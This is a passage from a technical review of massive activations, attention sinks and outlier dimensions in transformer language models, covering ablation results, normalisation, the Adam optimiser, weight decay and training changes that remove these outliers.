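To test the bias explanation, Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value, not tied to any token, in each attention head. Massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard one. Adding a learned sink token to the start of the text did not remove the massive activations, since a sink could still form in the usual way.

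Three simpler changes also failed to remove the massive activations. One added a learned constant to the attention output, which provides a bias but doesn't change the attention weights. Another added an extra key and value fixed at zero, which lets a head reduce its output but provides no bias. So neither change replaces everything that massive activations provide. The successful version had a learned key, so its attention score could vary with the query, but the experiment doesn't show whether the key or the value made the difference.

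### Sinks and massive activations can occur separately

Existing models produce attention sinks through normalisation, but a model can also produce them in other ways. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

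| Change to the setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

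Dynamic Tanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value in one dimension can't shrink the others. The model trained with it had more sinks than the standard model, but its largest activation was only 153. It still used the first token as a fixed reference point, by some other means. In the last row of the table, by contrast, the largest activation grew tenfold while sinks became much rarer.

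Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for attention sinks. Sinks almost vanish when a gate gives the model a direct way to turn down a head's output, which supports the idea that sinks serve this purpose. The gate has to depend on the current hidden representation to have this effect, since gates with fixed settings left the sink ratio above 40%.

Normalisation seems to be the main link between attention sinks and outliers in ordinary models. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a design with two normalisation steps strengthened both in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

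### Outliers as a way to rescale everything else

Qiu and colleagues extend this idea to outlier dimensions, which have no direct connection with attention sinks. They propose that both kinds of outlier change the size of the other components through a normalisation step, and call this "outlier-driven rescaling". In attention, the sink reduces the weight that softmax leaves for other tokens, and in the residual stream, the outlier dimension reduces the size of the other coordinates through RMSNorm.

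RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so scaling an entire hidden representation doesn't affect the next block. An outlier dimension increases the root mean square, which shrinks the ordinary coordinates after normalisation. A normalisation weight close to zero, like the one for dimension 304, removes most of the outlier itself.

Let s be the outlier's squared share of the vector, g the largest normalisation weight, and ε the outlier's own weight as a fraction of g. Qiu and colleagues prove that:

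RMS of the output ≤ g · √((1 − s) + ε²s)

The output reaches this limit when all the ordinary weights equal g. As the outlier's share of the squared magnitude grows, the rest of the vector is scaled down further. With a weight ratio of 0.004, close to the lowest value they observed, the limit falls to 0.71g when the outlier's share is 50%, 0.32g when it is 90%, and 0.10g when it is 99%.

#### Training with limits on the outliers

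Qiu and colleagues tested their account on models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. In some runs they clipped the residual stream throughout training, reducing any value above a threshold to that threshold. They repeated the clipping with gated attention, which removes most of the need for massive activations but leaves the outlier dimensions. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

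| Attention | Clipping threshold | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None (largest activation about 6,000) | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | 100 or 10 | Training failed |
| Gated | None (largest activation about 2,800) | 1.957 |
| Gated | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | 10 | 1.960 |

Models with ordinary attention could not train without values well above 100, but with gated attention, even a limit of 10 increased the loss by only 0.003. Massive activations therefore matter much more for stable training than outlier dimensions do, at least in this design. This is weak evidence that outlier dimensions help at all, because the table has one final loss per setting and a difference of 0.003 could be ordinary variation between runs.

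Better evidence comes from giving the model another way to rescale. After each RMSNorm, the group added a gate that multiplies every coordinate by an input-dependent number between 0 and 1. In the gated-attention model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, the outlier in dimension 304 largely disappeared, and the average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 54.8.

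A simpler gate, which multiplies the whole vector by a single number, reduced the outliers about as much. This gate can only rescale the vector, so the result supports the claim that the outlier dimensions were also rescaling it. However, the model performed about as well without this gate as with it. The full gate's benchmark gains probably come from its ability to adjust each dimension separately.

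#### Is rescaling essential?

Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, calls outliers "essential mechanisms for high-dimensional rescaling". Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue instead that massive activations are a by-product of a common model design, and that models can perform just as well without them.

The two groups disagree most clearly about Dynamic Tanh, which prevents rescaling through outliers. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss by 0.259, increasing perplexity by about 30%. In the other group's 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 10.0 with Dynamic Tanh and 10.1 without it.

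The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues tried rates from 0.0005 to 0.004, and plain Dynamic Tanh trained successfully only at the lowest rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003. Rescaling may therefore be useful mainly because it keeps training stable at high learning rates. Model size and training data also differed, so only a direct comparison could settle this. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why training needs rescaling.

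### Setting massive activations to zero or to their average

In a 2024 ablation of trained models, Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear (layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B) and let the rest of the computation run normally. The last column shows average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Average accuracy |
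|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests have two answer choices and the other two usually have four, so random guessing would score about 40%. Both models therefore lost all measurable ability. The infinite perplexity is probably due to numerical overflow, but it still means the predictions were extremely bad. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm.

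The normalisation example shows why setting the massive activations to zero is so destructive. Without them, the first token's ordinary coordinates become about 1 after normalisation instead of 0.004, which completely changes its key and value. The result is a state that never occurred in training, in which the attention sink is missing from later layers and heads that had contributed almost nothing add large contributions from irrelevant tokens.

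Replacing the values with their averages, by contrast, barely changes anything. Across 100 texts, the larger massive activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, about 5.5% of the mean. The smaller one varied by the same percentage. If the two rise and fall together, normalisation removes this variation.

Replacing a large value with zero tests whether the model depends on having a large value there, while replacing it with its average tests whether the model uses the value's variation across inputs. LLaMA2 depends heavily on having its massive activations but makes almost no use of their variation.

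Vision models give a similar result. In the large CLIP model, setting the two largest massive activations to zero greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification test, while setting them to their averages had little effect. Sun and colleagues also studied registers, which are extra learned tokens in some versions of the image model DINOv2. In the largest of these versions, the massive activations occur in one register. Fixing all of its registers to their average values in every layer left accuracy at 87.0%.

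### Removing outlier dimensions from BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT and related models depend on a few dimensions. They set the LayerNorm scaling factor and bias of each outlier dimension to zero in every layer, so that LayerNorm always output zero for that dimension. They then measured the loss on BERT's training task, filling in hidden words.

| Model | Unchanged | Random dimensions removed | Outlier dimensions removed |
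|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Removing the outliers from BERT-base meant changing only 48 numbers, but it made the model's perplexity about nine times as high. For RoBERTa, perplexity became about 350 times as high. In one example, RoBERTa without its outliers also replaced words that had not been hidden, often with nonsense.

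The damage from removing an outlier dimension depended on the task. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-base further on several language tests and then removed its two outlier dimensions one at a time. Removing dimension 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, but by only 2.2 on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability. Removing dimension 381 lowered the score by 4.4 points on STS-B and 22.2 on CoLA. If the two dimensions only rescaled the rest of the vector in the same way, removing either should do similar damage on both tests.

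BERT can also learn to work without these two dimensions. When the researchers removed both before the extra training instead of after it, scores fell by 0.7 to 2.9 points on every test. So a trained model can rely heavily on a dimension it could have learned to work without.

It isn't clear whether BERT uses the constant size of these dimensions or their variation, because setting the scaling factor and the learned bias to zero removes the two together. Setting only the scaling factor to zero would have removed the variation and left each dimension at its learned bias, which would be similar to replacing it with its average.

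### Why large dimensions in the last layer can be harmless

Timkey and van Schijndel seem to contradict these results. They found that removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changes the models' predictions, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues seriously damaged both models by disabling outlier dimensions throughout the network.

The depth of the intervention can explain most of the difference. Removing a value in layer 2 can change every later attention block. After the last layer, no attention blocks remain, so removing a value can affect only the final scores for possible next tokens. Late blocks in Llama and Qwen models have also cancelled the massive activations by then, so an experiment on the final output would not remove them.

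Even a dimension as large as XLNet's number 667 can have little effect on the output probabilities. Each token's score includes the dimension's value multiplied by that token's output weight. If all the weights are close enough to zero, the contribution is small. If they are larger but nearly equal, the dimension adds about the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels any shared amount. Either case would explain the result.

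Removing outlier dimensions from the last layer is not always harmless, though, since the ones Macocco and colleagues found there seem to make the model more likely to predict frequent words. A last-layer dimension's effect on the prediction depends on how its output weights differ between tokens, so it can't be judged from the size of the dimension's values alone.

The two studies may also have removed different dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues selected dimensions by their unusual weights, while Timkey and van Schijndel selected them by their contribution to cosine similarity. The results therefore don't conflict, but they don't show what would happen if the same dimensions were removed at every depth.

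### Three units that can disable a large model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found similar fragility in newer and larger models. They added random noise to the input, ranked the model's internal units by how much their activations changed, and set the top units to zero one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold. They did this for 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

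In Qwen2.5-72B, setting three units to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from about 10 to 22,400. Zeroing three units in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model raised it from 7.9 to 22,100. Both models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested. The paper's abstract links an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B. Some models were less fragile. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing 45 units raised perplexity only to 101.

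#### Are the units hidden dimensions?

Qin and colleagues call the units "neurons" and place most of them in the final projection of feed-forward blocks. They don't specify whether they zeroed the projection's inputs (feed-forward units) or its outputs (the amounts the block adds to hidden dimensions).

The four units that the group zeroed in the final projection seem more likely to be its outputs than its inputs. Each input is the product of two earlier feed-forward values, so zeroing either value also zeroes the input. If the four units were inputs, zeroing the most important earlier values would probably do similar damage. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked earlier values raised perplexity from 18 to 307, while zeroing the four units raised it to about 1.6 million. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the top 1,000 may not include the values that feed the most important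 inputs.

If the units are outputs, each unit is one layer's contribution to one hidden dimension, and some units may be the source of massive activations. In Llama and Qwen models, one or two early feed-forward blocks add nearly all of the massive activation. Setting those outputs to zero would prevent it from appearing, so this experiment would be almost the same as the one on LLaMA2.

Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not simply outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. This result rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't show that the units have ordinary values. The researchers' ranking of units could even favour those with large values, since noise can change a large output by a large absolute amount.

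When the group ranked units by activation size instead, zeroing up to 1,000 of them did much less damage, which counts against the overlap. The overlap could still be real if the ranking averaged over many tokens, because averaging would hide a value that is enormous at only one token. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports nearly the opposite result. It uses activation strength across several tasks to find a very small set of units whose removal causes collapse. Whether a study finds the influential units can therefore depend on how it measures activation size.

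#### Partial removal

Severe damage also requires disabling all of the units together. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any three of the four units left perplexity below 25, compared with 18 for the intact model. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the seven critical units raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, while setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million.

Normalisation would produce the same tolerance for halving. In the LLaMA2-7B example, halving both massive activations reduces the divisor from 47.6 to 23.8. The normalised massive activations stay at 55.1 and 32.5, and an ordinary value stays below 0.01, so the key hardly changes.

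Other results fit this explanation less well. Reducing the units in Llama-3.3-70B to 30% of their values raised perplexity to 2,194, although the explanation predicts little change as long as the massive activations remain much larger than the other activations. It also predicts that reversing the units' signs would reverse the sink's key and drive attention away from the sink, but perplexity rose only to 25.8. Either some of these units don't produce massive activations, or later layers respond to the units in ways the explanation omits.

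### Size, influence and information

Size, influence and information are different properties of a dimension. Size determines how much the dimension can affect a similarity score. Influence is how much the model's output changes when the dimension is removed. Information is what one can infer about the particular input from the dimension's value.

LLaMA2-7B's massive activations strongly influence the model, but their values carry little information about the text. The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in XLNet's last layer are also large, but they have little influence there. A unit's influence also depends on which other units have been removed, since removing any one of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B by itself has almost no effect.

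Researchers therefore can't tell from a dimension's large size whether it is safe to remove. Zeroing it in the layer under study tests its influence there, and replacing it with its average tests whether the model uses its variation. The second test gives only indirect evidence of whether the dimension carries information about the input, because later layers can ignore variation that a classifier trained on the activations could still read.

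## Why do a few dimensions grow so large?

A token can act as an attention sink when its vector is long and points in a nearly fixed direction. A model could spread that length across all of its dimensions, and then no single value would be unusually large. A full explanation therefore has to cover why a model develops such long vectors, why their length collects in a few coordinates, and what stops that length from growing further.

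### Why single coordinates are surprising

Each block reads the residual stream by multiplying it with a weight matrix, and writes to the stream through another matrix. Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If the stream holds Rx instead of x, adjusting the reading matrix W gives the block exactly the same input:

W x = (W Rᵀ)(R x)

If the writing matrices also apply R, the network computes almost the same function in different coordinates. Only the normalisation layers can break this symmetry.

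A vector pointing in a random direction has about 1/√d of its length in each of its d coordinates. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the first token's activation vector has 4,096 dimensions and a length of about 3,044, so a typical coordinate would be around 48 if the direction were random. But two dimensions hold nearly all of the length. Elhage and colleagues investigated why large values concentrate in individual coordinates. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions had values above 6.

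### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause because it has a separate learned weight for each dimension and subtracts the average of all coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned weight for the whole vector, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change how it works. The model performed just as well, and its activations had tails at least as heavy as before. Bobby He and colleagues later removed the learned weights from the normalisation, and that model had the highest kurtosis of the normalised models they compared. Outlier dimensions therefore probably don't require the outlying LayerNorm weights found in BERT.

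The other possible cause was rounding error. A computer loses precision when it adds a small number to a very large one, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating a trained model's coordinates. The loss rose slightly on average, but much less than it varied between training runs with different random starting weights, so the trained model did not need its original coordinates.

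Rounding could still have mattered during training, when the model also computes gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss. To check this, the group trained two models with built-in rotations. The first, described earlier, used a single rotation for the whole network, and its heavy tails reappeared without the rotation. The second used a separate rotation for every read and write, so no two blocks shared the same coordinates. It trained equally well but had only slight tails, mostly in early layers. Outliers thus seem to build up when many blocks work in the same coordinates, and the model doesn't need them to train well.

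### Adam treats each weight separately

The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v. It then changes the weight by:

−η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the step for a weight with a small but steady gradient nearly as large as the step for a weight with a large steady gradient.

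Adam's result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about equally. If the axes were turned by 45 degrees, both gradients would be about 0.7 in size, and Adam's equal steps along the new axes would combine to move only the first weight. Gradient descent would take the same path with either set of axes.

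Elhage and colleagues identified the Adam optimiser as the likely cause by ruling out other explanations, and they said their case was not conclusive. They did not train a model with a different optimiser.

He and colleagues did so in 2024. They used SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the gradients into axes it learns during training, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. They also built a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers, which scales down what it adds to the residual stream and limits the attention scores by normalising the queries and keys. The table shows results for a model with 125 million parameters. It uses the group's own version of kurtosis, which equals 1 when all dimensions are equally active.

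| Block | Optimiser | Average kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| Standard | AdamW with a larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 |
| Without usual normalisation | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| Without usual normalisation | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 |

AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight at each step. Rotating the axes also reduced outliers for a second optimiser, AdaFactor. A larger ε makes Adam's steps less equal in size, so the lower kurtosis in the second row also fits the optimiser explanation. In an image classifier, plain gradient descent produced smaller outliers than Adam.

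The results for normalisation seem to contradict those of Elhage and colleagues because the two groups tested different things. Elhage and colleagues kept normalisation but changed it to treat every axis the same way, and showed that it doesn't determine which coordinates grow large. He and colleagues removed the usual normalisation layers and showed that normalisation makes large values more likely to appear somewhere. They attribute the extreme outliers in language models to the combination of normalisation and an optimiser that scales each weight separately.

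The effect of the block holds at a larger scale. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and stayed below 10 without the usual normalisation, at about the same loss. A larger ε also kept it below 10, but made training much slower.

#### Fewer outlier dimensions, but perhaps the same anisotropy

A low kurtosis doesn't guarantee that the vectors are spread evenly. He and colleagues show this with an identity for n token vectors of d dimensions, scaled so that the average squared value is 1:

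n²d · kurtosis + (squared products between different dimensions) = (squared products between tokens)

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products of all pairs of tokens, so it is large when the tokens resemble one another. The left-hand side must then be large too. Either a few dimensions hold most of the magnitude, which raises the kurtosis, or many dimensions rise and fall together.

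With AdamW, the similarity between tokens mostly appeared as outliers. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with average similarity peaking above 0.8. The group found that this link depends on the optimiser. A model trained with SOAP could therefore have few outlier dimensions and still be strongly anisotropic, with its dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

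### How one block writes a massive activation

Training determines the weights, but a finished model still has to produce the large values each time it reads a text. In the Llama and Qwen models, most of a massive activation comes from one or two early feed-forward blocks. These blocks compute:

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x̄) ⊙ (W_up x̄))

The vector x̄ is the normalised input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. Because the formula multiplies two terms that both depend on the input, the output can grow with the square of the input.

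#### A shared trigger direction

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked this out for Llama 2 7B, where SiLU passes the relevant inputs through almost unchanged. Output dimension k is then a quadratic function of the input. In the dimensions with massive activations, a single direction s dominates that function:

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x̄)²

The number λₖ sets how strongly dimension k responds. The trigger direction s is nearly the same for all the affected dimensions, so they rise together, in proportions fixed by their λₖ.

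Squaring makes the response very selective. A normalised vector with 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64. If its cosine similarity with s is 0.5, the product s · x̄ is 32 and its square is 1,024. For a random vector, the product is typically about 1, so the response is roughly a thousand times weaker.

The first token lines up with the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so an attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it whatever text follows. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry of seven models in the first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the entries developed massive activations, though they rarely did so in other positions. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they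 undergo nearly the same transformation.

Feed-forward blocks of this kind amplify activations efficiently, but large activations can develop without them. In the group's 7-billion-parameter training runs, the largest activation was 3,818 with the standard block and 3,369 with an older design. It was still 688 when a single linear layer replaced the block, and 637 in a model with only attention blocks. In those last two models, the large values grew gradually over several layers.

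#### What normalisation adds

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the normalisation layer just before the feed-forward block also contributes to this growth. If all of RMSNorm's learned weights were equal, it would give every token's vector the same length. Because the weights are unequal, a token's vector ends up longer if most of its magnitude lies in dimensions with large weights. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, this happens to the first token far more than to the others, and the feed-forward block then amplifies the difference.

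When the group removed the normalisation step, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. When they removed that layer's feed-forward block instead, large values arose in the middle layers but faded in later ones. The feed-forward block therefore seems mainly responsible for the massive activation. The two explanations are compatible, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues already account for the normalisation weights by folding them into the matrices that follow.

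Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both place the jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, but their results for Llama-based models differ. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 of its instruction-tuned version, whereas Mao and colleagues found it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference may arise because the groups used different criteria and because the first token's normalised vector in Llama keeps growing after the jump.

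#### A single input dimension

In October 2026, Mao and colleagues traced the jump to one dimension of the feed-forward block's input, which is dimension 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model sequences of five random tokens and looked at the input to the second layer's block. In one such sequence, dimension 894 was 8.8 at the first token, while all the other dimensions were below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, dimension 894 ranged from about −0.8 to 1.0.

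They then fed the block random vectors with a few large values. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742. This is because, as the value x in dimension 894 grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of that vector comes from a single column of W_down, which already has a few huge entries, like a massive activation.

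The group found such a dimension in all six models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The dimension's index differs from model to model, and in three of them its value has to be strongly negative.

Mao and colleagues also object to the assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. At the first token, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after SiLU was 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B but 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they judged that only LLaMA-2-7B roughly satisfied the assumption. This is a fair objection to applying the derivation to other models, though Sun, Canziani and colleagues had said that the details differ between models. It weakens their main idea less, because SiLU can suppress most of the units in a block and still pass the few that matter almost unchanged, and the output would then still grow with the square of the input.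 If the trigger direction lies mostly along one dimension, the two groups may be describing the same mechanism.

The claim that this one dimension controls massive activations seems too strong. Mao and colleagues also overwrote dimension 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. With the original value of about 8.8, the share was 89%. It stayed near 89% for every replacement down to −2.5, including 0, which is normal for other tokens, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. A large value in dimension 894 can trigger massive activations by itself, but something else about the first token must keep the attention sink in place when that value is removed.

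### Do frequent words cause outliers?

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues studied BERT and RoBERTa and looked for the cause in the training text, where a few words are extremely common and most are rare. In BERT's outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, a token's value correlated with how often that token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much weaker in randomly chosen dimensions. When the researchers disabled both outlier dimensions, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom.

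Dimension 381 correlated most strongly with frequency in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also did the most harm. Dimension 308 correlated with frequency mainly in the early layers, but disabling it damaged word prediction most in the later layers.

A correlation can't show the direction of influence, so Puccetti and colleagues trained three small BERT models on altered text. BERT uses a special separator token to mark boundaries. The first model's text had a separator after every sentence, and the second's had about a tenth as many, one every 256 tokens. The third's again had one after every sentence, but random rare tokens replaced half of the occurrences of common words. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

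| Training text | Intact model | Without its most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Fewer common words | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model depended much less on its outliers, as the frequency account predicts. But it was also a worse model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could be part of the reason. The second model is harder to reconcile with the frequency account. If frequent separators caused outliers, having a tenth as many should have weakened the effect, but the remaining outlier became more important. The researchers suggest that a model with only one damaging outlier relies on it more.

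They conclude that outliers come from skewed word frequencies rather than from the transformer design itself. This is unlikely to be a general explanation, because their own tests also found outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, which does not process text. Disabling two of them lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in a speech model called Wav2Vec, and suggested that its small vocabulary was the reason. However, the XLSR-53 results described earlier show very large dimensions in a related speech model, although that study measured activations and not weights.

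The clearest evidence against word frequency as the cause comes from experiments by He and colleagues. The models were trained on the same text, so word frequencies were identical, yet the outliers nearly vanished with a different transformer block and optimiser. Frequency also can't explain massive activations at the first position, where almost every token in the vocabulary develops them, whether common or rare. It may still influence which tokens have large values in BERT's outlier dimensions.

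### Large values protect a token from large gradients

Yihong Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed another explanation, based on the gradients an attention sink receives during training, which McClendon and colleagues summarise and test. Training computes gradients backwards through the network, so each later token that attended to the sink passes part of its gradient back to it. The sink therefore collects gradients from many tokens and becomes a "gradient sink".

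Normalisation can weaken that combined gradient. For RMSNorm, the gradient that reaches a token's vector x obeys:

gradient before normalisation ≤ (largest normalisation weight) · (gradient after normalisation) / RMS(x)

In the LLaMA2-7B example, the massive activations raise the first token's root mean square from 0.2 to 47.6, so the limit on its gradient falls about 240-fold. A large value therefore has a large effect in the backward pass but does little harm in the forward pass, where normalisation removes the scale.

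Chen and colleagues tested whether gradients help create massive activations using V-scale, a change that weakens the gradients flowing back through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but attention sinks remained. The sinks could still have benefited from massive activations, so the shrinkage is good evidence that the gradients help create those activations.

McClendon and colleagues tested whether the sink's gradient is inversely proportional to its root mean square by removing large dimensions one at a time from a model with 51 million parameters. The product of the two was between 0.89 and 0.95 in every case, so the relation was close to inversely proportional. The test covers only a narrow range, since removing even the largest dimension changed the root mean square by about 5%.

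They also changed the weights that write the massive activation and then resumed training for 200 to 300 steps. After they set the weights to zero, the activation grew back. When they enlarged it during the stage when it would normally decline, training pulled it back down. For the same increase in root mean square, training removed 73% of the excess when they enlarged only the largest dimension and 71% when they enlarged the top 16 together. Training therefore seems to regulate the token's overall size, as the gradient account would suggest, rather than the value in any particular coordinate.

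This account explains why a token's vector would be long, but not why the length is concentrated in a few dimensions. It also doesn't set an upper limit, because the formula gives only the minimum length needed to keep the token's gradient small.

### Weight decay limits the size

McClendon and colleagues found that limit in weight decay. Each step of AdamW changes the weights w by:

w ← w − η(g̃ + λw)

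Here g̃ is the gradient after Adam rescales it, and λ is the decay strength. The gradient term makes the weights that produce a massive activation grow, while the decay term shrinks them in proportion to their size.

If the push to grow weakens as c/m, where m is the activation's magnitude and c is a constant, growth stops when c/m = λm. The peak is then:

m = √(c/λ)

Quadrupling the weight decay λ should therefore halve the peak. In the group's small models, the peak scaled with λ to the power of about −0.51 to −0.57, close to the predicted −0.5. The group chose the c/m form to match these peaks, which weakens this evidence for it. But a separate measurement also supports the form. A push of c/m makes the magnitude grow with the square root of time, and the relevant weights did grow that way before the peak.

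With no decay, the massive activation didn't peak during the experiment. The group also continued one training run from a point near its peak, with and without decay. The median size of all activations kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% even when the learning rate stayed constant. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger runs. Their 7-billion-parameter model's largest activation was 3,818 with the usual weight decay and 12,275 without it. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion reduced the largest activation to 1,848, which is consistent with it rising and then declining during training. Each setting had only one run, but the model was more than a hundred times larger than the 51-million-parameter one.

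Shrinking weights don't fully explain the decline after the peak. In one of the small models, the norm of the relevant weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the massive activation fell. McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

Besides favouring single coordinates in the first place, Adam helps to keep the large dimensions large. In Pythia, the raw gradients that support these dimensions amount to a growth rate of about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01, so with raw gradients alone the dimensions would shrink. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, which magnifies small, steady gradients enough to outweigh the decay, but random dimensions don't get this support.

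### Chance decides which dimensions grow

The developers of Pythia trained some of their models several times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. McClendon and colleagues compared the three largest dimensions of the sink token in three versions of Pythia-410m:

| Version | Three largest dimensions |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
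| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No outlier dimension appears in more than one run. The model has 1,024 dimensions, so if each run picked three at random, the chance that any two runs shared one would be only about 3%. This is expected if the architecture favours no particular coordinate, and it fits the earlier finding that two published copies of BERT-base have outliers in different dimensions.

Which dimensions grow largest is mostly settled early in training. In the default Pythia-410m, the eventual top three held the first three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000, though the fourth-largest dimension later collapsed. In the group's 51-million-parameter model, the largest dimension was first 221, then 308, and then 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000.

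The surviving dimensions are partly redundant. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m, removing any one of the top three reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate reductions.

### Training models without outliers

If one of these explanations is right, removing the supposed cause during training should prevent the outliers. Several groups have prevented outliers this way, though they did not all prevent the same kind of outlier.

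| Change during training | Result | Kind of outlier reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Learned key and value in every attention head | Massive activations disappeared in GPT-2 | Massive activations |
| Gate on the attention output | Largest activation fell from 3,818 to about 200 | Massive activations |
| Normalised block outputs, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | Largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92 | Massive activations |
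| V-scale | Massive activations shrank, attention sinks remained | Massive activations |
| Gate after each RMSNorm, added to gated attention | Largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 | Outlier dimensions |
| Block without the usual normalisation | Kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 12.0 | Not separated |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | Kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1 | Not separated |

The learned key and value and the attention gate both perform functions that attention sinks otherwise perform. A gate greatly reduces the largest activations only if it responds to the current hidden representation, and the same is true of its effect on sinks. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' runs, one such gate per head reduced the largest activation to 186, but gates with fixed settings left it at 1,800 to 1,900.

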